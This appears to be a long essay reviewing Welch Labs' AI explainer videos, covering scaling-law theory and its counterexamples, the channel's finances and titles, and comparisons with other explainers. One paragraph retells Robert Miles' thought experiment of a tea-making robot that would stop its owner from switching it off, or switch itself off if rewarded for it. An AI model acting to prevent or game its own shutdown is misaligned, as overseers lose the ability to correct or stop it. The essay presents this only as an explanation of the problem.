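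The theory did much worse on language. The measured exponent for model size is about 0.076, which implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan found at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2. Their theory gives only a minimum exponent, so the mismatch does not refute it. With 90 dimensions, the minimum is about 0.044. At that exponent, doubling a model's size would reduce the loss by 3%, compared with the 5% that Kaplan and colleagues measured. The real gap may be larger, since the method for estimating dimensions usually underestimates them when there are more than about 20.

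The theory also deals with model size rather than compute, which is the subject of the line in Welch's title. Sharma and Kaplan left compute aside because explaining its effect would require a theory of how training proceeds. So the title's "we don't know why" was fair in 2024.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) has since answered part of this question. According to the paper, no earlier theory could predict the exponents of any modern language model trained on real text. Its own theory predicts them when data is the limit, using two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more context. The theory has no adjustable parameters, and its predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of text.

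That makes the exponent look like a property of language more than of neural networks. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) reaches a similar view from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency falls in a regular way with its rank. It argues from this law to how vocabulary grows in longer texts, then to how their information content grows, and finally to scaling laws. It does not explain why language has these statistics.

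### Two papers that appear to cross it

Welch lists two papers in the video's description that "appear to pass the compute efficient frontier".

One is about choosing data. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) observed that many training examples teach a network almost nothing new, so they ranked images by difficulty, discarded the easy ones and trained image classifiers on the rest. Their theory predicted that if they discarded a fixed share, the error would eventually return to the usual power law. But when they discarded a larger share of larger collections, the error fell faster than a power law in the number of images kept.

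The gain depends on a good ranking. In the theoretical model, a small network ranked the data. If its weights pointed 10 degrees away from the correct direction, discarding more than 76% of a large dataset brought no further benefit. Most ranking methods also worked poorly on ImageNet, where even the best could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy.

Welch could fairly answer that this is a different line. The horizontal axis shows the number of images left after pruning, not compute, and the vertical axis shows classification error, not a language model's loss. Pruning also requires collecting the images that are later discarded and ranking the full set.

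In the other paper, *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), Tay, Wei and colleagues briefly continued training PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights and biases, on filling in missing passages as well as continuing a text. This took 0.16% more compute. A partly trained PaLM given the same extra training matched the fully trained original's average score on 26 language tasks, with less than half the total compute.

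This plot also has the wrong vertical axis. Tay and colleagues plotted task scores instead of loss, partly because the losses from the two kinds of training are not comparable. PaLM was also a weak baseline, since it was trained on 780 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommend about 11 trillion for a model of nearly that size. A model could therefore improve on PaLM and still fall short of the frontier that a model with a better balance of size and data would reach.

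Chinchilla's recipe, which Welch discusses in the video, is a better counterexample than either paper. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with $10^{21}$ operations each, one at the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended and one about 40% smaller. The smaller model was trained on more data and finished with a lower loss. It crossed the 2020 frontier in the sense that matters, because it used the same kind of network and the same compute.

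The title is therefore too strong if "AI" means everything that people might build. The line applies to a particular recipe, meaning a kind of network, a collection of text and a way of training. Welch's best defense is that a better recipe usually has its own line, which may be lower but just as shallow. A recipe that needs only a third of the compute lowers a line with an exponent of 0.05 by about 5%, and the next halving still requires a millionfold increase in compute.

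That defense does not cover every improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with compute and reaches a factor of about 350 at the scale of 2023 training runs. Changing the design can therefore make the line steeper as well as lower, which counts against the idea of a universal law.

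### Scaling since the video

Better algorithms have kept lowering the frontier. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, though the plausible range is under five months to over 14. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes the progress as less steady. It attributes 72% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which the models in the 2020 plot already were. It attributes most of the rest to Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training data.

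Simply making models larger looked less promising soon after the video came out. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article from late 2024, reported that the next generation of leading models had not improved as much as their developers expected. Developers also turned to other methods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reasoning models also write out long chains of intermediate steps, which shifts some of the compute from training to answering. The 2020 plot shows only how well a model predicts text after ordinary training, so these methods can make a model much better at solving problems without changing its position on the plot.

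Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide large changes in what models can do. The evaluation organization METR measures ability more directly. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, on mostly software tasks. If training compute grew for a year at Epoch AI's rate, the loss on the 2020 line would fall by only about 7%.

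## Audience, income and comparison with other explainers

Welch made the scaling video in 2024, his first year back at Welch Labs full time. He had tried to make a living from the channel before. At the end of *Why Deep Learning Works Unreasonably Well*, he says he couldn't earn enough and quit completely in 2019. He became a machine learning engineer, which he liked, but he "couldn't shake the feeling" that he should be making videos. He began posting on TikTok in 2022, and two years later he had enough momentum to try again.

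In 2024, Welch earned about half his old engineering income from sponsorships, posters, books and Patreon, a site where viewers pay creators monthly. He told viewers that this was so far "a much harder way to earn a living". His goal for 2025 was to replace his engineering income in full. He wants to improve how schools teach mathematics and science, but says he has to build a viable business first so that he can support his family while he works on it.

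### Where the money comes from

KiwiCo, which sells science and craft kits for children, sponsored the AlexNet video. Incogni, which gets data brokers to delete people's personal information, sponsored all three parts of *How Models Learn*, and Welch says it helped make a series of that length possible. In his advertisement in the border video, which lasts about a minute and a half, he says that after a few months as a customer he searched a people-finding site and found nothing about himself but a great deal about his wife. Neither company sells AI models, so neither has an obvious interest in what he says about them.

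Most of what Welch sells comes from his videos, including posters of the activation atlases. Since August 2025, patrons who pay $5 a month have received a signed paper cutout that appeared in a video, and those who pay $10 or more have received a larger one. Some of the cutouts date from 2017.

Welch Labs' *Imaginary Numbers are Real* is a 204-page book with 128 color figures. It costs $65, and Welch ships it only within the United States. The first 13 chapters follow his most popular series. He released these chapters in 2016, then corrected and expanded them and added exercises. The last two chapters cover Euler's formula and Schrödinger's equation. He also made videos about these subjects in 2024, so he could use the same research for both.

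Welch told The Aperiodical in June 2025 that his AI book, *The Welch Labs Illustrated Guide to AI*, should be out in December. The ebook came out that month, and the printed copies were due in January 2026. Anyone who ordered a printed copy got the ebook free. He hopes to work on school curricula once he has written several such books.

Patreon probably provides a small part of Welch Labs' income. Welch thanked 15 patrons by name under the AlexNet video in July 2024 and about 125 under the modular addition video in December 2025. At $5 to $10 a month each, 125 patrons would bring in $7,500 to $15,000 a year before fees. Some may pay more, and others may not be listed, but an income in that range would help explain why he also needs sponsors.

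### What the business rewards

A sponsor pays to reach viewers, so a video has to attract people and keep them watching through the advertisement. The border video is built to do this. In the first four and a half minutes, Welch shows 100,000 neurons failing at a task that 130 can do, and asks how that is possible just before the advertisement. The puzzle is real and the rest of the video answers it, so it serves both the sponsor and the teaching well.

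Before he quit, Welch named his videos like chapters of a textbook, such as "Learning To See [Part 13: Heuristics]" or "Self-Driving Cars [S1E2: ALVINN]". The newer titles open with a bold statement and put the subject in brackets, as in "The moment we stopped understanding AI [AlexNet]". Viewers who don't already know the bracketed term have to rely on the opening statement, which is often stronger than the video's argument, as with the claim that there is a line AI cannot cross.

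Welch Labs' *What the Books Get Wrong about AI [Double Descent]* (2025) is another example. The books are statistics textbooks such as *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Trevor Hastie and two Stanford colleagues. They teach that as a model grows, its error on new data falls and then rises again, because a large model begins to fit the noise in its training examples. Very large networks often break this rule. Their error can peak at about the size where the model can only just fit every training example, and then fall a second time, which is the "double descent" of the title. The textbook curve is incomplete for such networks but still describes many smaller models, so "wrong" is a harsh word for it. Hastie himself later co-wrote a paper on double descent. Welch had covered the older theory himself in the *Learning To See* episode "Bias Variance Throwdown".

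In 2026 Welch made two videos about Yann LeCun, who trained LeNet-5 and now argues that language models are the wrong route to better AI. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). According to *Yann LeCun’s JEPA Proposal* (2026), a set of notes on the first video, encoders turn inputs and outputs into abstract lists of numbers called embeddings. A JEPA model learns to predict the embedding of what is missing, so it doesn't have to predict every word or pixel. The second video includes a JEPA model with 1.6 billion weights that outperforms models with 7 billion. The title, "Yann LeCun's $1B Bet Against LLMs", doesn't mention JEPA or this result. daily.dev's *Yann LeCun's $1B Bet Against LLMs [Part 2]*, a page on a news site for programmers, has a label suggesting that the title could be clearer and more informative.

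### The audience and the turn to AI

Welch's first video, in 2014, had 1,000 views by the next morning. Saved copies of the pages for two later videos show 342,468 views for the AlexNet video, released on July 1, 2024, and 63,100 for the border video, released in August 2025. Neither copy shows when it was saved, so the view counts can't show whether his audience was growing or shrinking. No dated subscriber counts for 2024, 2025 or 2026 turned up.

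Welch Labs shifted toward AI in mid-2024. Between Welch's return and then, the channel covered the physics of the Manhattan Project, logarithms, a solar eclipse and Kepler's work on Mars. Next came a video on AlexNet, the first of eight full-length videos ending with *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Transformer* in March 2025. Five of the eight are about AI, and the other three are about Euler's formula, an equation of Kepler's and Schrödinger's equation. *How Models Learn* and videos on double descent and modular addition followed later in 2025. Welch released the eight videos in about nine months, close to his goal of one a month, and by June 2025 he had a couple of freelancers to help.

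Welch was partly returning to an old subject. Before 2019 he had made *Neural Networks Demystified*, the 15-part *Learning To See* and four episodes on self-driving cars. He had also just spent several years working in machine learning. The success of the AlexNet video gave him a commercial reason to continue, but he may well have made the later videos anyway.

He also seems to have tried out subjects in short clips. Before the full scaling video, the channel posted clips of about a minute on scaling laws, the compute-efficient frontier and the abilities that emerge in language models, then another announcing the full video.

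### A guest on 3Blue1Brown

Under the AlexNet video, Welch had recommended the videos about GPT on 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's mathematics channel. A year later, in July 2025, Sanderson published a guest video by Welch, *But how do AI images and videos actually work?*

It explains diffusion models. Training adds random noise to pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise so that a program can remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. A picture has too many pixels to plot, so Welch simplifies the problem, as he did with the map of Baarle-Hertog, by replacing the training pictures with points along a two-dimensional spiral. Noise sends each point on a random walk away from the spiral, and the model learns the directions that lead back to it.

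The spiral makes it much easier to understand why a widely used method for these models, counterintuitively, adds fresh noise at every step while making a picture. Without that noise, the points drift toward the average of the data instead of spreading out along the whole spiral. The average of many pictures is a blur, so adding noise leads to sharper results.

Welch also explains how a written prompt steers the process. The model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_p$) and once without it ($\epsilon_0$), and the program combines the two:

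$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_0+\alpha\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_0)$$

The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 exaggerates it, so the picture follows the prompt more closely.

### Three other ways to explain AI

Sanderson and Welch both animate with manim, and their videos can look alike, but they choose different examples. Sanderson's *But what is a neural network?* (2017) uses a network that reads handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons, ten outputs and 13,002 weights and biases. Sanderson first suggests that its layers might pick out edges and then loops, but in the next video he shows that the trained weights look almost random. Although reading digits is useful, nobody can draw what the network does to all 784 inputs at once. Welch uses a network that finds the Belgian parts of Baarle-Hertog. That task doesn't require a neural network,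 but Welch can draw every fold the network makes.

Sanderson generally goes further into the mathematics than Welch and devotes a whole video to the calculus of backpropagation. He uses less history than Welch, who often explains an idea through the failure that came before it.

StatQuest, Josh Starmer's statistics channel, starts with an even smaller example. *Neural Networks Pt. 1: Inside the Black Box* (2020) uses a medicine that works at a medium dose but not at a low or high one. The network has one input, the dose, and two neurons between the input and the output. Each neuron produces a bent curve, and the network stretches or flips the curves and adds them into what Starmer calls a squiggle. This is the same operation as Welch's folded sheets, with one dimension fewer. The drawings are plain and the video includes hardly any history, but Starmer works through the numbers one at a time,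 so a viewer could check every step with a calculator.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, usually begins with something a machine might do. In a 2017 video for the channel Computerphile, he imagines a robot whose only goal is to make a cup of tea. Its owner sees it about to step on a baby and reaches for the off switch. The robot can't make tea once it is off, so it has a reason to stop her. Giving it an equal reward for being switched off doesn't solve the problem, because it may then press the switch itself. The argument is about goals, so Miles uses little mathematics and doesn't need to explain how the robot's network works.

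Of the four, only Miles makes the danger of AI his main subject. Welch's AlexNet, scaling and modular addition videos are about how models work and how well researchers understand them, and he doesn't argue in them that AI is dangerous or safe. The modular addition video ends with a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training language models is more like summoning ghosts than building animals. The remark is about how strange the models are and doesn't clearly express a view about risk. The LeCun videos cover a dispute about the future of AI, specifically which design will work best. In his interview with The Aperiodical, Welch talked about education and didn't raise AI risk.

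The four also earn money in different ways. Sanderson relies on support from viewers and doesn't put sponsors' advertisements in his lessons, though 3Blue1Brown's website carries a profile of Patreon as an employer, in which staff describe what they enjoy about the work. Miles has been supported by patrons and by grants, including some from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on reducing large-scale risks. Starmer, like Welch, sells books. StatQuest offers its illustrated guide to neural networks as a 363-page PDF, and a review published by Unidata, which supports teaching and research in the Earth sciences, praises the programming exercises in every chapter. Welch depends on sponsors more than Sanderson or Miles does, so he has the most direct commercial reason to attract a large audience with each new video.

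### Do viewers learn anything?

The comments under the AlexNet video are full of praise. One person who had worked in the field for ten years wrote that nobody had ever described it to them so clearly. Another said that the pictures had helped them understand ideas they had struggled with for years. These comments are limited evidence of how well viewers understood the video, because YouTube tends to put popular comments first and people who got lost halfway through seldom stay to write one. Some viewers knew the subject well enough to dispute the title and the history of ReLU.

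The notes people publish about the videos suggest that they find the videos worth saving, but give little evidence of what anyone learned. *なぜディープラーニングは驚くほどうまくいくのか*, a Japanese blogger's long post on the border video, consists mostly of summaries marked as AI-generated, which repeat a garbled version of George Cybenko's name from the transcript. Notes on other videos contain uncorrected speech-recognition errors, such as "Neil Nandanda" for Neel Nanda and "Trevor Hasty" for Trevor Hastie. The notes on the first LeCun video credit Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

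A post on OpenAI's forum made a bigger mistake. *The Misconception that Almost Stopped AI* describes Welch's video of that name as a history of symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence from logic and hand-written rules. According to the post, the misconception was that such rules would be enough. The video is actually about the fear that gradient descent would get stuck in local minima. The post even reproduces the video's list of sections, which includes "Gradient descent" and "Why local minima are not a problem" but nothing about symbolic AI. None of the replies points out the mistake. Because the title doesn't name the video's subject, someone who had seen only the title could reasonably guess that it was about symbolic AI.

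Specialists' willingness to work with Welch is stronger evidence of his standing. Sanderson introduced him to 3Blue1Brown's audience. Nanda, Emmanuel Ameisen and Wes Gurnee discussed their research with him for the modular addition video; Ameisen and Gurnee worked on Anthropic's study of line breaks. This suggests that specialists trust him to explain their subject, though it doesn't show how much a typical viewer understands afterwards.

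The Japanese blogger touches on that problem when introducing the post, recommending the border video because it isn't too abstract and leaves viewers *feeling* that they have understood. Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien studied a similar feeling in *Easier Seen Than Done* (2018), which reports six experiments with 2,225 participants. In several of them, people who watched a short clip of someone performing a skill 20 times were more confident that they could do it themselves than people who watched it once. But when tested, they were no better at throwing darts, doing the moonwalk or playing an online game.

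Kardas and O'Brien did not test Welch's videos, and understanding why a network folds a map is different from throwing a dart. A viewer could learn the explanation without being able to train a network. Still, following each step of an explanation is easier than reproducing it, and a very clear video may keep viewers from noticing the difference.

In the last experiment, people who had watched a juggler became less sure of their own progress once they had held the pins themselves, which suggests a partial remedy. Exercises can give learners the same kind of check, and Starmer's book has them in every chapter. Welch's book on imaginary numbers also has exercises, and viewers of the border video can try to answer his request for a better wide network.
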